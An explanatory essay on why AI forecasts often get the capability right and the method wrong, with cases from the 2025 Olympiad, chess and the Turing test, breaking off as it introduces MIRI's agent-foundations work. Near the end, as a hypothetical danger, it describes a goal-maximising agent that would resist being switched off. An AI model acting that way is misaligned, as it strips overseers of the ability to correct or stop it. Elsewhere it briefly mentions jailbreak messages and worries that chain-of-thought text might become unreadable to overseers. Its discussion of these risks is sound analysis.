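# AI forecasts that predicted the capability but not the method

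## Predicting what AI will do and predicting how

People who forecast artificial intelligence predict what AI systems will be able to do, and many also predict which technique will get them there. One prediction can come true without the other. Shortly before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school mathematicians, Greg Burnham estimated in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* that AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in a language a computer can check, had a 70% chance of a gold medal if Google released its results. Burnham gave large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, a 5% chance of producing either a truly creative solution or a solution to one of the two problems that are usually hardest. That month, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold with proofs written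 in ordinary English.

One commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an online thread about the result, noted that many forecasts did not distinguish between the two kinds of system, even though success by each should change people's minds in different ways.

A capability forecast is a prediction that AI will reach a stated level of performance, usually by a date. A method forecast is a prediction of the technique by which AI will reach that level. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) drew nearly the same line in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They separated predictions that date a milestone from what they called plans, which are claims that a particular way of building AI would work if someone tried it. Each forecast can be right or wrong, so there are four combinations:

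- Both right: in 2020 researchers found that language models improved steadily with size and data, and many expected bigger models to go on improving. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% that year to over 86% by 2024, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey for the research organisation RAND.
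- Capability right, method wrong: AI won Olympiad gold in 2025, but with proofs in English.
- Capability wrong, method right: developers expected self-driving cars to recognise the road with trained neural networks, and the cars do, but Mitchell (2021) could still list them in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* among long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected.
- Both wrong: the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, hoped for a significant advance in one summer by describing features of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them.

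Real cases fit these categories only loosely. AlphaProof includes a language model, so a forecast of only "neural networks trained on mathematics" would have been right about the method it used at the Olympiad. Vague forecasts about method are more likely to be right but less useful for planning.

### Why the method is harder to foresee

Many capability forecasts come from extending a trend, and a trend in performance carries no information about method. The best-known recent one is the time-horizon chart of METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR collected 228 software tasks and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. It then ran AI systems on the same tasks and recorded the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the basic model. If p is the chance that a given system completes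 a task that takes a person time t, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α stands for the system's ability and β for how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β, and the system's "50% time horizon" is t = 2^(α/β). For GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, it comes to about four minutes.

The inputs are the times humans take on tasks and records of success. They don't include a system's size or what its makers rewarded in training. Release dates are added only when someone draws the chart, and Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth in it as "entirely empirical". Extending the line forecasts capability but not method. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a non-causal model, and give Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, as a very successful example.

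But a forecaster with no view about causes has little to go on when the trend changes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, but about every 131 days since 2023. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses method to decide which rate to extend, arguing that the faster pace will probably end once one training technique, reinforcement learning, takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* hedged between the two rates, with a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was then measured at around 12 hours, only two and a half months after the model before it.

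Beliefs about method also affect forecasts that give only a date. Forecasters disagree about whether more computation and data will be enough for present designs to match people across most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues regard this as arguably the central disagreement over when AI will reach that level. Forecasters who think present designs will be enough tend to name the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think the field needs new designs name later decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2031 through a new design, the first group would have been more accurate about the date but less accurate about the method.

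### Five methods and one goal

The other reason is that a goal can usually be reached in more than one way. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described five routes to superhuman machine intelligence. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain, work from pure mathematics, rely on brute computing force, or scan a brain and copy it; or people might first improve their own minds and then build the machine. Bostrom thought several of these routes should eventually succeed, but wrote that nobody knew which would succeed first.

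Suppose five methods each have an independent 20% chance of producing a capability by 2030. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the capability arrives with probability 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%. A forecaster can therefore expect the capability with some confidence while thinking that each method will probably fail. If the capability does arrive, each method has only a 20% chance of having produced it first. A forecaster who predicts that method A will get there first therefore has a 67% chance of being right about the capability, but only a 13% chance of being right about both the capability and the method.

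A method can also succeed without being first. Given that the capability arrives, the chance that method A succeeds by 2030, whether or not it is first, is 0.20/0.67, or about 30%. Something similar happened at the Olympiad. A footnote in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) mentions a third system, from the company Harmonic, that solved the same five problems with computer-checkable proofs. The people who expected formal proof to be good enough for gold were right, but they were wrong to expect it to get there before the language models.

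Assuming that the methods succeed or fail independently overstates the chance that at least one works, because methods share causes of failure. They may all need the same chips, funding or scarce data, or the problem may be harder than anyone thinks. Suppose all five methods need a kind of cheap hardware that has a 50% chance of appearing, and each then has an independent 40% chance of working. Each method still has a 20% chance overall, but the probability that the capability arrives falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46%.

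| Assumption | Chance that the capability arrives | If it arrives, chance that the likeliest method came first |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent methods at 20% each | 67% | 20% |
| Ten independent methods at 20% each | 89% | 10% |
| Five methods at 20% each, all needing hardware with a 50% chance | 46% | 20% |
| Five methods at 20% each that all work or all fail | 20% | 20% |
| One favourite at 50%, four independent rivals at 10% each | 67% | about 62% |

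Shared causes of failure lower the capability forecast, to 20% in the extreme case, and do not improve the method forecast. The method is easier to predict when there is a clear favourite. In the last row of the table, the capability is as likely as in the first, but the favourite comes first in about 62% of the cases where any method succeeds, assuming that each method has a steady rate of success over the period. Another method still comes first in more than a third of those cases. The table also makes the method look easier to predict than it is, because it assumes that the list of methods is complete. An unlisted method raises the chance of the capability and lowers the share of every method on the list.

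### What the scores reward

Forecasters measure their accuracy with scoring rules, and the usual rules score only predictions of outcomes. The most common is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains for beginners. It equals (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* lists 0.086 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

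Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, each gave a 70% chance of an AI gold medal in 2025. Ann gave 65% to computer-checkable proofs getting there first and 5% to ordinary language, while Ben gave the reverse. On the question "will an AI win gold?" both score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is very good. Their scores differ widely when the question is split by method. On "ordinary language first" Ann scores 0.90 and Ben 0.12; on "computer-checkable proofs first" Ann scores 0.42 and Ben nearly 0. Ann's average across these two questions is 0.66, much worse than if she had given 50% to both.

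Forecasters rarely predict what AI will do separately from how it will do it. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI, made a public bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano agreed that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, a factor of two, because Yudkowsky's probability was twice his own. He also warned that the bet would reveal little about deeper matters, since they seemed hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Christiano later posted terms under the prediction-market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that allowed proofs in any formal system or in natural language. By the time Yudkowsky won, one reader of the original post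 had lost track of which models of the world had led the two to disagree.

A forecast that predicts the capability but not the method is good enough for someone who only needs the date, such as an Olympiad organiser who is worried about cheating and wants to know when a machine can solve the problems. But a forecaster who was right for the wrong reason will carry that reason into the next forecast, and somebody who designs safeguards may rely on it.

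### How the systems work and how people check them

Nearly all the systems that matter here are neural networks, programs with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters from data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Scaling means improving a model by using more data, parameters and computation while keeping much the same design. Researchers measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, separately from inference compute, the number the trained model uses to produce an answer.

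The case for scaling rests on the observation that a model's error falls roughly as a power of its training compute. Error is proportional to C^(−a) for some small number a, so every doubling of C cuts it by the same fraction, about 3.4% if a = 0.05. These small reductions add up because compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Sarma and colleagues. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years.

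Search is a different way to use computation, in which a program tries many possible moves or steps and compares where they lead. For example, a chess program looks ahead through millions of positions, and a theorem prover tries one logical step after another until it completes the proof. A system can combine search with scaling, which is another reason forecasts about method are hard to grade.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a reward based on how it did, and adjusts to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning. These steps are usually in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Outcomes often take less work to grade. For example, a program can compare a short answer with the correct one. According to Epoch AI,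 reinforcement learning for mathematics relied heavily on problems with short answers before the 2025 Olympiad.

A proof can take two forms. An informal proof is a mathematical argument in ordinary language, and human readers or other models judge it. A formal proof is in a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean, a widely used programming language and proof assistant, is the one that AlphaProof writes. A very small example is

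`theorem add_nothing (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding zero to a natural number n leaves n unchanged. The part after it is the proof, a single word meaning that both sides compute to the same thing. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks the proof. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of informal mathematics into formal statements and proofs like these.

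The kernel cannot detect a statement that differs from what the mathematician meant. If somebody types the wrong theorem and proves it correctly, the kernel accepts the proof. A specification states precisely what a proof must establish or what a program must do, and whoever asks for the proof or program still has to get the specification right.

Verification-based oversight applies the idea to AI generally by having people accept an AI's output only after a check that does not depend on trusting the AI.

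### What a safety plan takes for granted

A method assumption is something a safety plan takes for granted about how future AI systems will be built or will work. Planners often adopt one from a forecast without deciding to. A forecaster predicts a capability and mentions the most likely method, and a planner designs a safeguard to suit that method. When the capability arrives when predicted, the forecast looks like a success, and nobody has an obvious reason to reopen the plan.

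A laboratory might have decided in 2024 to let an AI do mathematics with little supervision, expecting it to write proofs in Lean, where the kernel would catch mistakes. A year later, AI had the expected capability, but the best-known proofs were in English, which the kernel can't check. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade each of its model's proofs and required them to agree. This works well for six problems but would work poorly for six thousand.

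Armstrong and colleagues recommend uncovering hidden assumptions of this sort, but acknowledge that once an assumption is explicit, the model can't tell us about futures in which that assumption fails. A safeguard that depends on an assumption is likewise no help if the assumption fails. Bostrom preferred the mathematical route to machine intelligence partly because its builders would be more likely to understand what they were making, and he hoped they could prove theorems about how the system would behave as it grew more capable. If builders reach machine intelligence by brute force, there may be no such theorems to prove. A commenter in the thread on OpenAI's medal thought that most of the reasonable hopes for aligning systems built on language models depend on a faithful chain of thought, one that reflects how the model really reaches its answer. The commenter worried that pressure to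 save words in training would turn the text into jargon that no person could read.

Checks on outputs seem less vulnerable to surprises about method. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a student, a search program or a language model, so a surprise about how the author works does not weaken the check. But the proof has to be in Lean, and participants in the same thread disagreed about what that implies. One said proofs are easy to verify in principle, since someone can translate them into a formal language and run the checker. Another replied that OpenAI's researchers had called them hard to verify in practice, because they are pages long and take experts hours to grade. Both were right about July 2025. If a surprise about method comes, a plan that relies on checking will depend on how good the translation is by then and on whether someone competent reads the translated statement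 before trusting the proof.

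## Chess: human-like selection was expected, large-scale search won

Before any computer had played a full game of chess, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), described two rival approaches, type A and type B. A type A program examines every legal move, every reply, and so on to a fixed depth. A type B program follows only the lines that look promising, pursues checks and captures further than quiet moves, and stops where the position has settled.

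Both types need a way to score the positions where they stop searching. Shannon's example formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and takes the difference between the two sides. The program then uses a procedure called minimax, which works backwards from these scores and assumes each player always picks their best move.

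Shannon expected type A to be slow and weak. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities and three moves by each side give a billion. At a million positions a second, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes per move to search only three moves ahead. By contrast, when the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, the master in one session considered 44 positions in total.

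Shannon favoured type B programs, which search selectively. But he thought they should calculate much more than people do, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns. Later forecasters mostly dropped this reservation.

The first programs seemed to support the preference for type B. Lecture notes from UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) list an early type A program that beat weak players on a simplified 6×6 board, and a type B program that played the full game like a passable amateur. The type B program also ran on a computer with a clock nearly four times as fast, so the comparison was hardly fair.

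### What the forecasters expected

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had delivered the text at a banquet in Pittsburgh in November 1957. The two men, both among the founders of AI, expected the champion to come from heuristics, the rules of thumb people use when they have no exact procedure. In extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), they announced the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving that would both explain human thought and let computers simulate it. They also admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

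Newell and Simon's own chess program, NSS, which they wrote with Cliff Shaw in 1958, followed the same idea. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*, it used well-known chess strategies to reduce the number of moves it had to explore. The mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the predictions in print. In *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his complaint as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and then answered it point by point.

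Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who was world chess champion for most of the period from 1948 to 1963, spent much of his later life on a program called Pioneer. He wanted it to search only a very small tree of moves aimed at specific goals, such as winning a particular piece, because he believed that masters think this way. Pioneer solved some composed endgame positions but never became a competitive player. Another Soviet program, Kaissa, won the first world computer chess championship in 1974 with a type A search, which examines every legal move to a set depth.

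In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds and formal systems, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would be generally intelligent, and might decline a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding this far-fetched even in 1979.

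The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the trend in chess ratings, which are calculated from players' results. In 1990 he put the leading program at 2400 and the human champion at 2800. He later explained that programs had been gaining about 45 points a year while the best humans' ratings stayed flat. At that rate, the 400-point gap would close in about nine years. *Our Concept of Ourselves*, part of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, cautiously allowed "one or two decades", while his February 1993 column *The virtual book revisited* states the prediction more boldly, as the end of the 1990s.

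By then, large-scale search looked like the likely method. Simson Garfinkel's *Trying to Make Computers More Like Humans*, a 1990 review of Kurzweil's book, described Deep Thought, a machine that evaluated a million positions a second. World champion Garry Kasparov had said in January 1988 that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

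### How Deep Blue won

Deep Thought's designers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue, which lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Its search was essentially Shannon's type A, made practical by a shortcut that Shannon had left out of his calculations.

The shortcut is alpha-beta pruning, and a tree with nine final positions is enough to show it. White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. High scores are good for White.

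| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Black's best reply leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +8 | −6 |

1. The program scores all three replies to A. Black would choose the one worth +1, so White can already be sure of +1. This guaranteed score is called alpha.
2. It turns to B, and the first reply scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less, a ceiling called beta. Since beta is now below alpha, B is worse than A whatever the other two replies are worth, and the program skips them.
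3. It turns to C. The first reply scores +3, which settles nothing, but the second scores −6, so it skips the third.
4. It plays A, having scored six positions out of nine.

Full minimax would also have chosen A. Alpha-beta pruning never changes the answer, unlike type B selection, which may discard the winning move because it looks bad at first sight. The number of positions the program scores depends on the order in which it tries the moves. If it had tried C, then B, then A, it would have scored seven.

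Alpha-beta's advantage grows with the size of the tree. With b moves in each position and a depth of d half-moves (single moves by one side), minimax scores b^d positions. Knuth and Moore, in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975), proved that with perfect ordering and an even d, alpha-beta needs to score only 2b^(d/2) − 1. For Shannon's three moves by each side, with b = 30 and d = 6, this reduces the count from 729 million to 53,999, and his 16 minutes to about a twentieth of a second. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Shannon and the early programmers preferred type B partly because they didn't know about alpha-beta. Type B stayed more popular until the 1970s.

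Deep Blue's search also depended on fast hardware. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of its builders, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips attached to 30 ordinary processors. IBM usually gave its speed as 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it typically looked about twelve half-moves ahead along every line, and much further along forcing ones. At that speed, searching twelve half-moves ahead would have taken about 84 years without pruning and about seven seconds with perfect pruning.

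But Deep Blue also contained a lot of chess knowledge. Each chip scored positions by checking for about 8,000 features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and the team set many of the weights by hand. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine and pointed out its misjudgements, and he and other grandmasters prepared its openings. The team improved both the speed and the evaluation between the two matches, so the 1997 result doesn't show how much each contributed.

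### Who was right about what

| Forecast | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: champion by 1967, through human-like heuristics | Wrong by 30 years | Mostly wrong |
| Botvinnik: master strength from a small tree built around goals | No firm date | Wrong |
| Hofstadter: only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone | No date | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: champion by about the end of the 1990s | Right | Left largely open |

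Whether the prediction in the first row came true depends a little on how strictly one reads it. Deep Blue won an exhibition match, not the championship, but Simon's proviso about the rules covers that. When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask for a citation for the chess prediction, Simon replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. That is hard to accept, because his ten-year forecast took forty years to come true. He was closer on method than the table shows, because NSS also used an early form of alpha-beta. But he and Newell had promised a machine that solved problems as people do, and Deep Blue examined more positions in a second than a grandmaster does in a lifetime.

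Kurzweil's forecast did best because it used a steady trend and needed no theory of chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the ratings of the best programs rose roughly in a straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of earlier progress. The trend held while programmers still disagreed about technique. The Irvine notes, written in the spring of the rematch, describe the dispute between type A and type B as unsettled.

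### The knowledge came back

After 1997, chess programs began to achieve more while examining fewer positions. In 2002 Deep Fritz, running on eight ordinary processors, drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, one of Kasparov's successors. It examined about 2.5 million positions a second, little more than 1% of Deep Blue's speed. Kurzweil credited better pruning based on pattern recognition. Tueschen (2003) reposted Kurzweil's argument in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess* to rebut it, objecting that the result of a commercial show match depended on how Kramnik chose to play. Eight games are weak evidence, but much stronger evidence came later.

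In 2017 the Google company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with the rules and no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. A neural network learned from 44 million games against itself, played in about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. For any position the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. AlphaZero then grows a tree, one position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the largest value of

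Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the lines already tried through that move, and P is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets the weight on exploring. When the path reaches a new position, the network estimates the result there, and the program updates the averages along the path. The program rarely tries a move with a low P unless the alternatives turn out badly. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

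AlphaZero's search is much closer to type B. Shannon had sketched a function, h, to decide whether a move was worth exploring, and AlphaZero's move probabilities, P, do that job. He had also considered a program that would adjust its own scoring formula after each game, though he thought the available methods impractical. AlphaZero played a 1,000-game match against a 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading conventional program, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero's success also encouraged researchers to expect that tree search would help language models reason.

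In 2020 Stockfish's developers borrowed half of the idea, keeping alpha-beta search but adding a small neural network to score positions. Yu Nasu had invented the network's design for shogi, or Japanese chess. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the score instead of recomputing it, and an ordinary processor can still handle millions of positions a second. The new version was far stronger, and in 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation.

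A year later, another DeepMind team removed the search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They took positions from ten million human games, had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move, and trained the network to predict those estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move once and picks the best, without examining possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, though Lichess ratings run higher than official ones.

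The network still depended on search in two ways. When several moves were all overwhelmingly winning, it tended not to settle on one, so the team let Stockfish choose. More importantly, although the network plays without searching, it learned from Stockfish's searches. Its training data contained about 15 billion estimates at a twentieth of a second each, or roughly 24 years of search on a single machine.

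In chess, computation repeatedly replaced knowledge that people had written down by hand, first through search and later through learning. "Search beat knowledge" is a poor summary of this history. It fits 1997 fairly well if knowledge means a human expert's rules for which moves to ignore, but it does not fit Deep Blue's 8,000 features, and it fits AlphaZero even less.

### The "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized this claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that when researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a system, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls. General methods that can use more computation overtake such systems because computation keeps getting cheaper. His first example is chess, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two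 methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

The main objection is that the winning methods also contain plenty of human design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that image-recognition networks work well partly because people built in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. People also choose the architecture and collect the data, so human ingenuity has moved to those tasks. Chess partly supports him, because Stockfish's network is fast thanks to a design that exploits how little a single move changes, and AlphaZero needs the exact rules to look ahead.

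Brooks is right about that, but the kind of design matters. The strongest chess programs still use assumptions about the structure of the problem, but no longer use advice about good play of the sort grandmasters gave the Deep Blue team. Sutton's lesson has a greater weakness for a forecaster because it fits too many methods. Deep Blue's search, AlphaZero's mix of search and learning, and the transformer's learning all count as confirmations. Somebody who believed the lesson in 1990 would have bet correctly against Botvinnik, but could not have told which of the three would come first.

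### What the victory was evidence of

Before 1997, many people treated a computer's win over the world chess champion as a test of machine intelligence in general. Kasparov described the expectation as "the dawn of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2018). Simon and Newell had presented chess alongside a claim that machines would eventually handle the full range of problems that people do. Shannon hoped that a solution to computer chess would act as a "wedge" for other tasks, including translation and logical deduction.

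These hopes depended on the method. Suppose an observer in 1990 thought there was a 10% chance that general machine intelligence was close. The observer also gave a computer a 90% chance of beating the champion by 1997 if general intelligence was close, and a 5% chance if it was not. A win should then raise the 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. But if fast search can win without general intelligence, the 5% might have to be 80%, and the same win would raise the 10% only to 11%.

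After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov later said it was only as intelligent as an alarm clock. A 1997 commentary on the Washington Examiner website called machines that emulate human thought "a bust at chess" and said that the successful ones "simply calculate". Hofstadter lost interest in the result. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says that Deep Blue's play tells us nothing about how people play.

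The critics had a good argument, even though Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that people would respond to defeat by thinking less of chess. Davis, writing between the two matches, noted that Deep Blue could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. Its chips could only play chess, and IBM closed the project soon after the second match. AlphaZero's method also worked for Go and shogi, but those games also have exact rules and a definite result.

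## Conversation: brain models and designed agents were expected, text prediction delivered

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game for judging whether a machine is intelligent. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the judge that they are the human. If judges can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Ray Kurzweil, whose trend line had worked well for chess, predicted that a machine would pass this "Turing test" by 2029.

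This time Kurzweil also had a specific method in mind. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, explains his reasoning. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and databases of scans and brain models were growing about as fast, so he expected working models of the brain to follow soon after the data. He predicted that by the end of the 2020s engineers would have the hardware and software to emulate human intelligence completely, and a machine like that could hold a human conversation.

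### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity the winner chooses. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor stressed that the test is demanding because a machine would have to communicate through text alone at least as competently as a person.

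The rules, which the two men published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much stricter than anything Turing wrote down. Each man appoints one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge then interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. Everyone may invent a life story. At the end each judge labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

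- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 4, its median is 3. It meets the second condition if the foils' medians are 4, 2 and 1.

A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass, and this could decide the bet. Suppose each of the three judges independently has a 30% chance of mistaking the computer for a human. The computer then fools two or more judges in 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 21.6% of trials. Ignoring the ranking condition, it has a 52% chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only a 1% chance of passing all three.

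The rules allow the computer to use any technology except biological neurons. The bet is therefore only about capability, and Kurzweil can win it with a machine that isn't based on brain scans.

He can also call for a test before the final session in 2029. In 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing a Turing test, Kurzweil rejected the claim and said he expected many similarly dubious ones. The bet was still open in October 2025. By then forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in answer to a question by Matthew Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

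### How a text predictor holds a conversation

The machines that learned to converse were language models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more likely. The penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 1 bit for a word given a probability of 50% and 6.6 bits for a word given 1%.

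To predict text well across a large part of the internet, a model has to learn grammar, facts and the ways different kinds of people write. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and reward the answers that people prefer. The trained model can imitate many kinds of writer, and a few lines of instructions at the start of a conversation select which one it imitates.

Kurzweil was closer on hardware, since training models to predict text needs the cheap computation he had forecast. Neural networks take their name and some early ideas from the brain, but their makers did not develop the software by scanning brains.

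### The 2025 test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game in its standard form, with one judge, one person and one machine. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid volunteers from Prolific, a website for online studies. A judge chatted with both candidates at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The 1,023 games they analysed typically lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

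The researchers tested two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with and without a "persona" prompt that told the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. The software delayed every reply to imitate reading and typing.

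| System | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Prolific volunteers chose it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges guessing at random would take the machine for the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with its persona much more often, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was compared with. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges weren't guessing.

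The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that the result still depended on tricks, since the model needed coaching to play a slangy introvert and ChatGPT without the coaching lost to ELIZA. Only GPT-4o lost to ELIZA, and by a margin too small to be meaningful. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored higher than ELIZA, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group of judges. Marcus is partly right about the tricks. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk, and judges were unusually accurate when they picked a candidate as human for not knowing something. The persona helped by making the machine seem less knowledgeable. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence, but they argue that a machine can't beat real people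 just by avoiding the obvious mistakes.

Kapor's terms are much harder. His judges would have two hours with each candidate, while the San Diego judges had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations. The committee could also choose expert judges who would know how to catch a language model. The San Diego judges did best when they said something strange or typed a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a chatbot drop its instructions, but few tried either. A character who answers in fewer than five words would also be hard to keep up through a two-hour interview. GPT-4.5's 73% is strong evidence that text prediction can produce convincing small talk, but weak evidence that it would have won Kurzweil's bet.

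### Agents with a goal written in

While Kurzweil expected brain models, researchers who worried about advanced AI were preparing for an agent built around an explicit goal. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) recalls that around 2015 many of them imagined people giving a general AI a particular goal, often as a mathematical function written in a programming language. The AI would then pursue that goal exactly, even where it differed from what people meant.

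The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on the theory of such agents. In the simplest version the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[U | a]

where U is a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and E[U | a] is the score the agent expects if it takes action a. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated the danger in a 2017 talk with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After one bucket the broom might be 99% sure that the cauldron is full, and another bucket would make it 99.9% sure. U contains no term for a flooded floor, so another bucket is always worth carrying. Switching the broom off would make a full cauldron less likely, so a clever enough broom would also try to prevent that.

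MIRI's research programme, which it called agent foundations, had three parts.

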